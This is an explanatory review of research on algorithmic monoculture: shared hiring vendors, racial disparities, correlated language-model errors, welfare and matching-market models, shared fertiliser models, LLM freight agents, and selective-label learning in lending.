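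The researchers estimated how often applicants would be rejected everywhere by chance. If Ann applied to companies X, Y and Z, they calculated how often three random applicants, one to each company, would all have been rejected. The observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. As a rough illustration, if each position independently rejected 42 per cent of its applicants, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation, as would about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The study's baseline is more exact because it uses each position's own rejection rate.

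Applicants rejected everywhere they applied might still have been accepted elsewhere. An algorithm can score people for jobs they never sought, so Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 random applicants through 495 models, and obtained results for 939 of the applicants. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, so the vendor's models were far from identical.

Real applicants don't apply to 495 jobs, so a more realistic version limited them to positions connected to their real choices. A position counted as connected if its model had also assessed someone who shared a model with the applicant. Applicants would then need to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Getting an interview would take still more applications, because a recommendation only puts an application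 in front of a recruiter.

### Whether the shared vendor explains the shared rejections

Several employers with nothing in common might all reject a weaker applicant. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the pymetrics data include no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. After two applications, 58.2 per cent of the invented applicants had heard from nobody, against a predicted 57.7 per cent. After four, 28.9 per cent had heard from nobody, against a predicted 33.3 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of total rejections in their own data may be distinctive to screening by a single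 vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants' résumés to be equally appealing to each employer, apart from traits under study such as name, age and club memberships, so employers had little reason to agree about the applicants. Real applicants differ in strength, and ordinary recruiters might agree about them much more often. The researchers also had to group résumés that matched on the traits under study and treat each group as one person. A better test would follow the same real people through employers with separate screening methods.

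Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their paper for the university's AI institute, says that such tools "increase racial bias" and reject the same people at every employer they apply to. That is stronger than the evidence allows. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains no causal evidence.

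### Racial disparities that an average conceals

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators investigate a hiring method if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is too large to be chance. Pymetrics passes this test if an auditor pools all its recommendations. It recommended 58.3 per cent of White, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic, 53.3 per cent of Asian and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. Researchers from the company had earlier reported no disparity that would prompt scrutiny.

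Pooling positions can hide disparities that point in opposite directions. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates could still look equal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, which is how the rule normally works. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82, or 10.6 per cent, failed the test for Black applicants. These positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions failed, and those positions received 14.7 per cent of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the failing positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

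The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model. In the interview with Smith, Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also notes that the models are trained on data from each firm's existing staff, who may not be very diverse. A single employer with its own software could have the same problem, but when employers share a vendor, a game that disadvantages one group enters many employers' models at once. The study does not test how much of the disparity arises this way. It also does not establish that any employer broke the law, since an employer may be able to defend a method that is necessary for the job.

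### Shared mistakes among language models

Multiple-choice tests reveal more about shared mistakes than a record of rejections does, because two models that are both wrong can choose the same wrong answer or different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The paper compared this with models that pick at random among the wrong answers, which would agree a third of the time on a question with four options.

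Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often models agree with how often their accuracy alone predicts they would. In the simplest version, two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time should be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of questions. Goel and colleagues also used the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers, and they too found more agreement than expected. This could undermine oversight, because a developer who uses one model to check another gains little if both make the same mistakes.

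Such results would be more useful if a buyer could tell in advance which models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how different two models' texts were by compressing them. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and C(xy) the length of both texts compressed together, the distance between them is

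(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

Two texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Some of the distance only reflects which characters a model uses most. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes in every text, measured the distances again, and kept only the differences that the scrambled texts did not account for.

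They then gave the same models ten unrelated benchmarks and recorded how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this rate for chance, partly by using the other 36 models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Pairs whose writing differed more tended to give the same wrong answer less often. The partial correlation was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. The corrected rate fell from 0.167 in the band of pairs with the least diverse writing to 0.086 in the band with the most. Difference in meaning by itself barely changed the rate, which went from 0.141 to 0.139.

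The correlation of −0.216 is modest, and corresponds to about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in the ranking of pairs. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but Tieman and Markou could rule out zero on only four. The result also depends on the scrambling step, because greater raw compression distance between texts was associated with slightly more joint failure. Nobody has yet used the measure to choose a set of models and then checked whether the set fails less often. For now, the measure could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it could not replace testing the models directly on the buyer's own cases.

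### How much agreement to expect

Every claim that models agree too much relies on a null model, which describes how often they would agree if only certain permitted factors connected them. Suppose the two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time take a test in which half the questions are easy, and both always get those right. On the other half, each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other. They will agree on 76 per cent of the questions, instead of the 68 per cent expected from their accuracy alone. A researcher who allows only for accuracy will therefore find eight percentage points of excess agreement, even though the models have nothing in common except the test.

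Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that many findings of monoculture are fragile for this reason. Two of them have contributed to this research themselves. Nikhil Garg worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Manish Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper whose definition of algorithmic monoculture much of this research uses.

Their first experiment reanalysed two collections of test results. HELM has 72 language models, many of them well-known commercial ones, and 14,042 questions. The other, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has 451 mostly open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 11,994 harder questions. Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which gives the chance that model j is right on question i as

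Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so difficulty also includes how strongly a wrong answer attracts models in general. After fitting the formula, they subtracted the predicted result from the actual result on each question. If these differences are positively correlated between two models, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

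When Jo and colleagues used a null model that gave every question the same difficulty, the AI models appeared strongly correlated, much as Kim and Goel had found. Letting difficulty vary was enough to remove most of this apparent monoculture. The correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows that how correlated models appear depends on which other models are in the analysis. They trained 57 models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, and the rest were logistic regressions and neural networks. When they analysed the random forests alone, allowing for some cases being harder than others, the forests seemed almost uncorrelated. The forests began to look correlated only when the researchers added the other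 kinds of model, and finally 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random. The same thing happened with HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and gradually added those from all the other developers.

Monoculture is hardest to detect where it is most complete, because analysts cannot observe difficulty directly and instead infer it from how many models get a question wrong. An analyst who studied only the ten lenders whose shared credit score treats mill wages as safe would see all ten misjudge the mill workers. The analyst would conclude that mill workers are hard to judge, and would attribute none of the errors to the shared score. Adding a few lenders who look at savings and judge the mill workers correctly would show that these borrowers were hard to judge only for the first ten.

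Jo and colleagues prove general versions of both results. A flexible enough null model can make any pattern of agreement look independent. An extreme one could give every question a hidden label listing the models that will get it right, which would leave no agreement to explain. Jo and colleagues also show that the possible error in the fitted abilities and difficulties grows as the models and questions become less varied, roughly in proportion to 1/√h, where h measures the variety.

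Jo and colleagues leave open whether the HELM models show monoculture, because those models differ mostly along a single scale of ability and may be too alike to reveal what they share. The team concludes that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models, which fall into two clusters that match developer and model family rather than skill at particular kinds of question. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance which sources of agreement count as benign, and to report whether their findings hold under other reasonable choices.

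The hiring study has the same problem. Its baseline accounts for how selective each position is but not for how strong each applicant is, and accounting for applicants' strength would probably shrink the excess. But every model in the data comes from pymetrics and relies on the same games, so an estimate of strength from those data would confuse poor candidates with people who are only poor at the games. Whatever null model is used, separating the two would require results from a second vendor or data on job performance.

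The objection applies less to Tieman and Markou. Their correction allows for tempting wrong answers but not fully for differences in difficulty, so it may overstate how often models fail together in general. But their main finding compares pairs of models on the same questions, and difficulty common to all pairs is less likely to produce a difference between the pairs.

### Harm that does not depend on the explanation

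Toups and colleagues considered correcting for difficulty but decided against it. They argue that difficulty is always difficulty for someone, so a correction would build one group's point of view into the measure. For example, the researchers had no trouble labelling the photographs they looked at from among the faces that all three commercial systems got wrong. A null model fitted to the three systems would attribute those failures to the difficulty of the photographs.

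They also care about systemic failure because of the harm to the person. Going from no job offers to one changes somebody's life far more than going from one to two, and a person whom every system fails cannot get redress by switching. An applicant whom no system recommends has the same problem whether the cause is a shared vendor, shared training data or a set of games that nobody with a tremor could play well. The raw share of people whom every system fails is therefore the right measure of harm, and it needs no null model. On the test of faces, that share was 18 per cent, however much of it was due to difficulty.

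This answers Jo and colleagues only in part. Rejection by everyone is not always wrong; Bommasani and colleagues (2022) give the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. When vacancies are limited, one person's rejection by every employer may also mean that someone else gets a job, so the harm to individuals does not by itself show that more people end up without work. How to reduce joint failure also depends on its cause. If lenders misjudge the mill workers because every lender bought the same score, a regulator can help by encouraging a second supplier. If the workers' records do not show who can repay, a second supplier won't help, and lenders need different information.

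## Why institutions choose the same system, and what it costs

Ten lenders may each have a good reason to buy the same credit score. If the score predicts repayment better than a lender's own staff can, a lender without it may lose good borrowers to its rivals. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that choices like this can leave everybody worse off, even when nothing unusual happens. Their main example is hiring.

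### Two firms and one shared list

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a software vendor. The software is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same list, while the two recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest person on its list who is still available.

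Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. One way to describe ranking errors is the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking shrinks by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If the factor is 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the software, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the software does so 60 per cent of the time. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

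| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the software | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm does better with the software whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it and get 123.6 each. They would have got 124.1 each if both had kept their recruiters.

The firm that chooses second is worse off. When both firms switch to the software, the first hire improves from 142.9 to 147.2 on average because the list is more accurate, but the second hire gets worse, from 105.4 to 100. Nearly half of that drop comes from stronger competition, since a rival with better information takes the best candidate more often. The rest comes from losing a second opinion. The second firm's own recruiter would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh, but now the firm has to take the next name on a list that may already have led its rival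 to the wrong candidate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the next candidate on that list. The second is that a firm that chooses after its rival does better if the rival used a less accurate ranking.

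1. Start with software that is exactly as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses the software would then prefer its recruiter, because the recruiter's list is independent.
2. Improve the software until its extra accuracy exactly makes up for the lost independence, so that this firm no longer cares which it uses.
3. At that point, two firms with the software get the same total as a recruiter choosing first plus a recruiter choosing second after a software user.
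4. Two firms with recruiters would get more, because a recruiter choosing second does better after another recruiter than after a software user.
5. Improve the software very slightly again. Each firm now strictly prefers it, but the two together still do worse than with recruiters.

The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can make everybody's journey slower.

### How large the loss is

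In the example above, the loss is less than half of 1 per cent, and it arises only if the software is slightly better than the recruiters, putting the best candidate first between 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the software would keep its recruiter, and above it, the two firms would be better off sharing the software.

Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 per cent in another case with three candidates. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got a value of about 0.551 using the software and 0.552 using recruiters, where candidates are worth between 0 and 1. The loss can be much more serious when a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces. Kleinberg and Raghavan could then construct cases in which two firms would profit under the best arrangement but lose money when both use the software.

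Sharing a ranking is harmless with some kinds of error. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking one name at a time, and better candidates are more likely to come next, so the next name on a shared list is as good as a fresh choice from the remaining candidates. With fifteen candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, the firm choosing second can even do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

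So a more accurate shared system doesn't always produce better decisions overall, but the model gives little reason to expect heavy losses in ordinary conditions. A small, steady loss is also hard to notice.

### Markets with many firms

Independent judgements can matter far more when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with more applicants than jobs, where all firms want the same people but see only estimates of their value. In a monoculture, all firms see the same estimate of each applicant, while in a polyculture each firm has its own. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimated value is above its cutoff, and applicants take their best offer. The cutoffs adjust until all the jobs are filled and no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches.

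Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if her highest estimate is above the cutoff. Suppose each firm's error can be anything from −10 to +10. With hundreds of firms, nearly every applicant will find one that overrates her by almost 10, so her highest estimate will be close to her true value plus 10. Because almost everyone gets the same boost, ranking applicants by their highest estimates puts them in nearly the right order. As the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, no matter how inaccurate each firm is.

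This result holds only if large errors are rare enough, as they are with the bell curve. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, showed that the opposite happens when very large errors are more common. An applicant's highest estimate then depends mostly on whether some firm has wildly overrated her. With enough firms, every applicant has the same chance of a job, whatever her true value. In a simulation with exponentially distributed errors, which lie between the two cases, adding firms changed little. We cannot tell from the mathematics which kind of error real recruiters make.

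Applicants may prefer monoculture. Peng and Garg found that everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets her first choice, because if one firm makes her an offer, every firm does. Under polyculture, successful applicants more often settle for a lower choice. A strong applicant may face a trade-off, because polyculture makes her almost certain of some job but less likely to get the one she wants. Polyculture also gives a larger advantage to people who send many applications, who tend to be wealthier. In the American college admissions figures that Peng and Garg cite, applicants who sent fifteen or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

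### A limit on the loss when firms can choose

The firms in that model cannot choose whether to share an estimate. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) let any number of firms choose among any number of shared and private rankings, then hire in random order. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg worked on the two-firm model.) Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when no firm can gain by switching rankings on its own, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total.

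The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. For each firm, it checks whether an earlier firm has already hired the person this firm would have hired under the best arrangement.

- If the people already taken account for at least half of the best total, firms have hired them anyway, so the actual total is at least half of the best.
- Otherwise, more than half of the best total is still available when each firm's turn comes. A firm could switch to the ranking it would have used under the best arrangement and, on average, do at least as well as that available person. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least that much between them.

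The loss can approach half. Suppose a market has one star, one runner-up who is almost as good, and a huge number of worthless candidates. One shared ranking always puts the star first but orders everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top without showing which they are. If every firm uses the ranking that puts the star first, only the firm that chooses first makes a good hire. Each firm may still prefer this ranking to the other because it might be the one to choose first.

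The bound requires that each ranking be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it puts the others. If a ranking can be biased, so that the right order is only 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best total can be up to

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

times the actual total. When the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, this limit rises from 2 to 5. With no restriction on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

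The bound also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, which fits lending poorly because a bad loan loses money. The two-firm cases in which a potential profit becomes a loss show that no similar ratio can hold when values can be negative.

### Who misses out when places are fixed

Raghavan has since defended monoculture in a paper with the philosopher Brian Hedden. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) considers three objections: that monoculture shuts people out, that it affects how much control people have over their prospects, and that it makes poor use of information.

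The objection about exclusion is that anyone a shared algorithm rejects has nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan reply that once one firm hires the top candidate on a shared list, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates this way, ten people end up without work, the same number as if every firm had its own list. Polyculture changes who those ten people are, but more people find work only if it creates more jobs.

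Separate lists can still exclude a disadvantaged group, even if, as a critic might point out, one biased algorithm is more likely than 90 biased algorithms. A candidate can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if every firm puts a different person first. If algorithms ranked people at random, any given group would face the same risk of exclusion under both systems. If every available algorithm put one group or another last, a monoculture would be certain to exclude a group. If no algorithm did so, only a polyculture could exclude a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to think any of these cases more realistic than the others. Pymetrics' models, which put Black applicants at a disadvantage for some positions but not for most, fall somewhere between the second and third cases.

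Polyculture also doesn't guarantee that people take turns missing out. Suppose two firms each hire one person. One ranks the candidates Ann, Ben, Cal, and the other ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann, so Ben gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, Ben still gets no job. If the firms had shared a single list and reversed it, whoever was last in the first year would have got a job in the second.

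Hedden and Raghavan found the argument about control equally inconclusive. A single algorithm gives applicants one obvious target to manipulate, but under polyculture an applicant can also pick one firm and manipulate its system.

These replies succeed where the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one. That describes hiring and college admissions fairly well, although Hedden and Raghavan note that some searches may fail when firms pursue the same people. Diagnosis is different because two hospitals that read scans with the same model can both miss the same tumour, and no other patient gains from the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

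### Accuracy and shared ensembles

Hedden and Raghavan take the argument about accuracy more seriously. One of their three replies is that the errors of real polycultures are not independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and separately built algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Another is that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared system overlooks.

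The remaining reply is that a monoculture can use all the information in a polyculture. A vendor could combine the separate systems into one ensemble and give its scores to everybody. Hedden and Raghavan tested this with 1,000 simulated candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three arrangements:

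- In the ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate.
- In the polyculture, every firm had its own estimate.
- In the ensemble monoculture, all firms shared the average of the polyculture's estimates.

The simulation ran 1,000 times for each number of firms tested. In one version, the firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs to fill and all the firms hired at once. The ensemble always hired the best people, the polyculture came a close second and the ordinary monoculture was some way behind.

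Every firm in the ensemble monoculture uses the average of all ten firms' estimates, whereas a firm in the polyculture uses only its own. Averaging cancels errors, so the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√10, or about 0.16.

This gain, like polyculture's, shrinks when errors are correlated. If the ten errors had a correlation of 0.5, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.37, and adding more systems could not bring it below 0.35. The simulation assumed independent errors, so it probably overstates how much an ensemble of real systems would gain over a single one. An ensemble may also be impractical. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining the judgements of many hiring managers would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of the software. They think perhaps the most compelling objection is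 a different one, that shared systems try too few unproven options.

### Whether the defence covers sudden shocks

None of the three objections concerns a sudden shock. Hedden and Raghavan mention crop failure in their introduction, but only to warn against a quick analogy with farming. Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left shocks aside to show that monoculture can do harm without them. So whether the defence works when a paper mill closes depends on how well each of its arguments applies to a shock like that.

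The argument from fixed places applies poorly to lending. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend, but that amount can fall in a crisis. If a shared credit score drops below the cutoff for most of the town, all ten lenders can keep their money rather than lend it to other borrowers.

Competition gives lenders little reason to prepare for a shock. A lender that looks at savings instead of wages will do better than its rivals after the mill closes, but it may lose business to them for years beforehand. The welfare bound does not fill this gap, because it compares average totals and does not limit how bad the worst year can be. Its condition on rankings may also fail after the closure, since a score that treats mill wages as safe could rank most laid-off workers above borrowers who are now more likely to repay.

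Ten separate models may still make correlated errors, because they may all rely on mill wages. An ensemble that averages those models would rely on mill wages too, so it wouldn't fix the problem. And if the ensemble goes offline, every lender loses it at once.

### Ten institutions that may fail together

Whether joint failure matters more than accuracy depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Suppose ten institutions can either share a model that fails 8 per cent of the time or use independent models that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the shared model fails, all ten institutions fail. The average number of failures is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 with the shared model and 10 × 0.10 = 1 with separate ones. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, sharing does less harm on average.

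Now suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so that two failures do four times as much harm as one. This might be true of lenders in the mill town. When one lender refuses a shop a loan, the shop can try another. When all ten refuse, the shop may close and its employees may default on their own loans. The average harm from the shared model is

0.08 × 10² = 8

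For n separate models that each fail with probability p, the average of the square is the variance plus the square of the average:

np(1 − p) + (np)² = 0.9 + 1 = 1.9

If harm grows with the square of the number of institutions that fail together, sharing a model does about four times as much harm as using separate ones, even though the shared model is more accurate. With separate models, five or more institutions fail together only 0.16 per cent of the time. Separate models do less harm as long as harm grows with the number of failures raised to a power of about 1.13 or more.

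The separate models must be reasonably independent, though. If the failures of any two have a correlation of r, the average squared harm becomes 1.9 + 8.1r. Separate models lose their advantage once r exceeds about 0.75. At that correlation, when one model fails, each of the others has about a 78 per cent chance of failing too. At lower correlations separate models still do less harm, so the correlated errors observed in real polycultures are not enough to justify sharing a model.

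### Fertiliser recommendations

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, applies the same idea to farms. If one model recommends too much fertiliser on a single farm, the main cost falls on that farmer. If thousands of farms use the model and it makes the same mistake on all of them, there may also be wider costs, such as pollution. The total loss is the average of

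½ × (mean of the squared errors) + ½λ × (square of the mean error)

where the means are taken across all farms. The left-hand term is the private loss to farmers. The right-hand term is the wider harm, and λ sets how much it counts. Errors peculiar to single farms largely cancel in the mean error when there are many farms, but an error that comes from a shared model does not.

Suppose that the best model has an average squared error of r₁ and the next best has r₂, and that a share ρ of each model's squared error is common to all its users. If the two models' common errors are independent and there are many farms, moving some farms to the less accurate model reduces the total loss when

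λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

For example, if the second model's squared error is 10 per cent higher and a quarter of it is common to all users, λ only has to exceed 0.2.

Belgaid took published error rates for nine kinds of model on five Moroccan cereal systems and calculated the best mix of the three most accurate models for each system, allowing farmers' average squared error to rise by no more than 10 per cent. The mixes reduced the modelled loss by between 10.89 per cent for irrigated wheat and 41.53 per cent for silage maize. Most farms kept the most accurate model, from 57 per cent for silage maize to about 92 per cent for irrigated wheat. Splitting farms equally among the three models would have raised this error by between 23 and 99 per cent.

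These gains depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Belgaid set λ at 20, far above the level at which a second model becomes worthwhile (between 0.35 and 2.34), so a benefit from diversity was almost guaranteed. The main calculation also treats the common errors of different models as independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the gains fall to between about 1 and 16 per cent, and at 0.95 they practically disappear. A high correlation would not be surprising, because all nine kinds of model learned from the same dataset and the same six soil and location measurements. The models also learned to reproduce an existing online tool's recommendations, so their errors are differences from that tool's advice, which may not match what the crops need.

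### Freight agents with the same favourite

A shared preference need not produce lasting concentration if the popular option has limited capacity. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers used language models to choose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each shipper's model ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first with room left. Carriers raised their prices when they had to turn loads away.

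In the main condition, where every shipper used an OpenAI model, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day. Models from Anthropic and Google favoured the same carrier when given the same set. The three leading carriers received 79 per cent of first choices on average. This share settled at 42 per cent by the end of the month, whereas random choice would have produced 18 per cent. Agents turned away by the favourite tried carriers with few or no customer ratings, and some of those carriers built up good records.

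This supports the view that scarcity forces firms with the same ranking to spread out. But during the adjustment the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and the shippers' surplus, which is the value of the service minus what they paid, fell by half. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite took longer to lose customers but ended up with about the same share, so the capacity limits caused most of the shift.

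Buying models from different suppliers had no clear effect. With the shippers split almost equally among the three vendors, the leading carriers' share of first choices was 41 per cent, against 46 per cent without the split, and the difference could have been chance. Only five runs used mixed vendors, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left cut the share to 29 per cent and roughly doubled the shippers' surplus. This helped because agents could avoid a full carrier before being turned away, even though they still used the same model.

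The simulation tested ordinary crowding, and no carrier broke down or closed. A carrier's reliability affected the ratings agents saw but not whether a load arrived. The simulation therefore does not show how well the market would cope if the carrier most agents preferred suddenly stopped running.

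## How avoiding error today reduces learning

Some of the freight agents had to try unproven carriers because the proven carriers' lorries were full. A lender whose model always picks the applicant rated most likely to repay may never find out who else would have repaid, because nothing forces the lender to try anyone else.

### Greedy choice and the upper-confidence-bound rule

Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates. The player pulls one arm at a time and learns only about that arm, so they have to divide their pulls between exploiting the arm that looks best and exploring others that might be better.

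A greedy player always pulls the arm with the best average so far. Suppose a lender in the mill town can lend to mill workers, 90 per cent of whom repay, or to market traders, 95 per cent of whom repay. The lender doesn't know these rates, so it starts with one loan to each group. The mill worker repays, but the trader falls ill and defaults. The averages are now 100 per cent and 0 per cent. Every later loan goes to a mill worker, because the mill workers' average can never fall to zero once one of them has repaid.

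The chance of this start is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent. More starting loans would make such a trap rarer but not impossible. The lender gets no warning, since its loans to mill workers perform as well as it expects. If the worse group's first loans had happened to do well instead, the lender would have kept lending to that group and corrected its estimate as the group's average fell.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, avoids the trap by favouring options about which little is known. One common version gives each group the score

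average repayment so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of loans so far, n is the number made to that group, and ln is the natural logarithm. After one loan to each group the bonuses are equal and the mill workers are ahead. But even if every mill worker repays, after six loans they score 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 and the traders score 0 + 1.89 = 1.89. The seventh loan goes to a trader, and if she repays, so does the eighth. A group's bonus shrinks when the lender tries it and slowly grows when the lender neglects it, so the rule never abandons a group for good. The lender also keeps returning, more and more rarely, to groups that really are bad risks.

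### Rejections that never become data

A model that learns from an institution's records can have the same problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a lender sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees job performance only if it hires the candidate. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. The records therefore show wrong acceptances, such as loans that default, but not wrong rejections, such as the software's rejection of Steve Jobs in Loi and van der Plas's story.

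Suppose 800 mill workers and 200 traders apply for loans, and the model accepts all the mill workers and rejects all the traders. Eighty mill workers default, so the lender measures an error rate of 10 per cent. But 190 of the traders would have repaid. The model is wrong about 270 of the 1,000 applicants, or 27 per cent. Testing it on held-out loans would not reveal the higher error rate, because those loans all went to mill workers.

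Next year the lender refits the model to its new records, which contain hundreds more mill workers but no new traders. The model's predictions become more precise for the kinds of people it already accepts but don't improve for the rest, so it rejects the traders again. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining on accepted people alone can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining on everyone would reach. This can happen even if the decisions don't affect how people behave.

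The problem also occurs outside lending and hiring. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from fields including diagnostic testing, child welfare and financial auditing. A hospital that tests only the patients its model flags will not find the disease in unflagged patients until they return with worse symptoms.

Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) found that it has only modest potential to improve credit models. Correcting the evaluation of a model looked more promising, with an estimated profit gain of about 8 per cent when a lender used the corrected figures to decide how many applicants to accept. Neither method provides much information about a group whose members the lender has hardly ever accepted.

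A lender that approves some applicants at random can observe outcomes for people it would otherwise have rejected. *Profits and Social Impacts* used data from three microcredit lenders that had done this, in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia. It estimated that two of them could have raised their average profit margin on loans.

### One shared record or several separate ones

If ten lenders learn from the same record of past loans, one run of bad luck can mislead them all. Hedden and Raghavan, who otherwise defend monoculture, modelled this with two options and a long line of users who each choose greedily. In the monoculture, every user sees all earlier results. In the polyculture, users belong to k separate groups and see only their own group's results and a small starting sample shared by everyone. At the end, an observer pools all the records and checks which option has the higher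 average.

Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, this observer fails to identify the better option more often under monoculture:

1. A group of greedy users eventually settles on one option for good. Given the starting sample, let w be the chance that it settles on the worse one.
2. A monoculture has only one such group, so the observer's chance of failure approaches w.
3. In a polyculture, if some groups settle on each option, the observer ends up with plenty of results for both and can tell which is better.
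4. If every group settles on the better option, the observer also gets the right answer. The remaining case, in which all k groups settle on the worse option, has probability wᵏ.
5. Unless w is 0 or 1, wᵏ is smaller than w.

If w is 10 per cent, three separate groups reduce the chance of failure to at most 0.1 per cent in the long run. A shared starting sample can remove this advantage. In the lending example, the first two loans made it certain that a greedy lender would ignore traders, so w was 1. Ten lenders that all started from those two loans would all ignore traders, even if they kept separate records afterwards. If each had made its own first loans, all ten would almost never have the same bad start.

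The theorem is also about what the observer can learn, which may differ from what users get. Each separate group is as likely to settle on the worse option as the single shared group would be, so in the long run separation helps the average user only if somebody compares the groups' records and tells users which option is better.

In simulations with 1,000 users, Hedden and Raghavan drew each option's true success rate at random from a distribution centred on 50 per cent. Monoculture did worse at every starting sample size they tried, and the observer failed less often as the number of groups increased.

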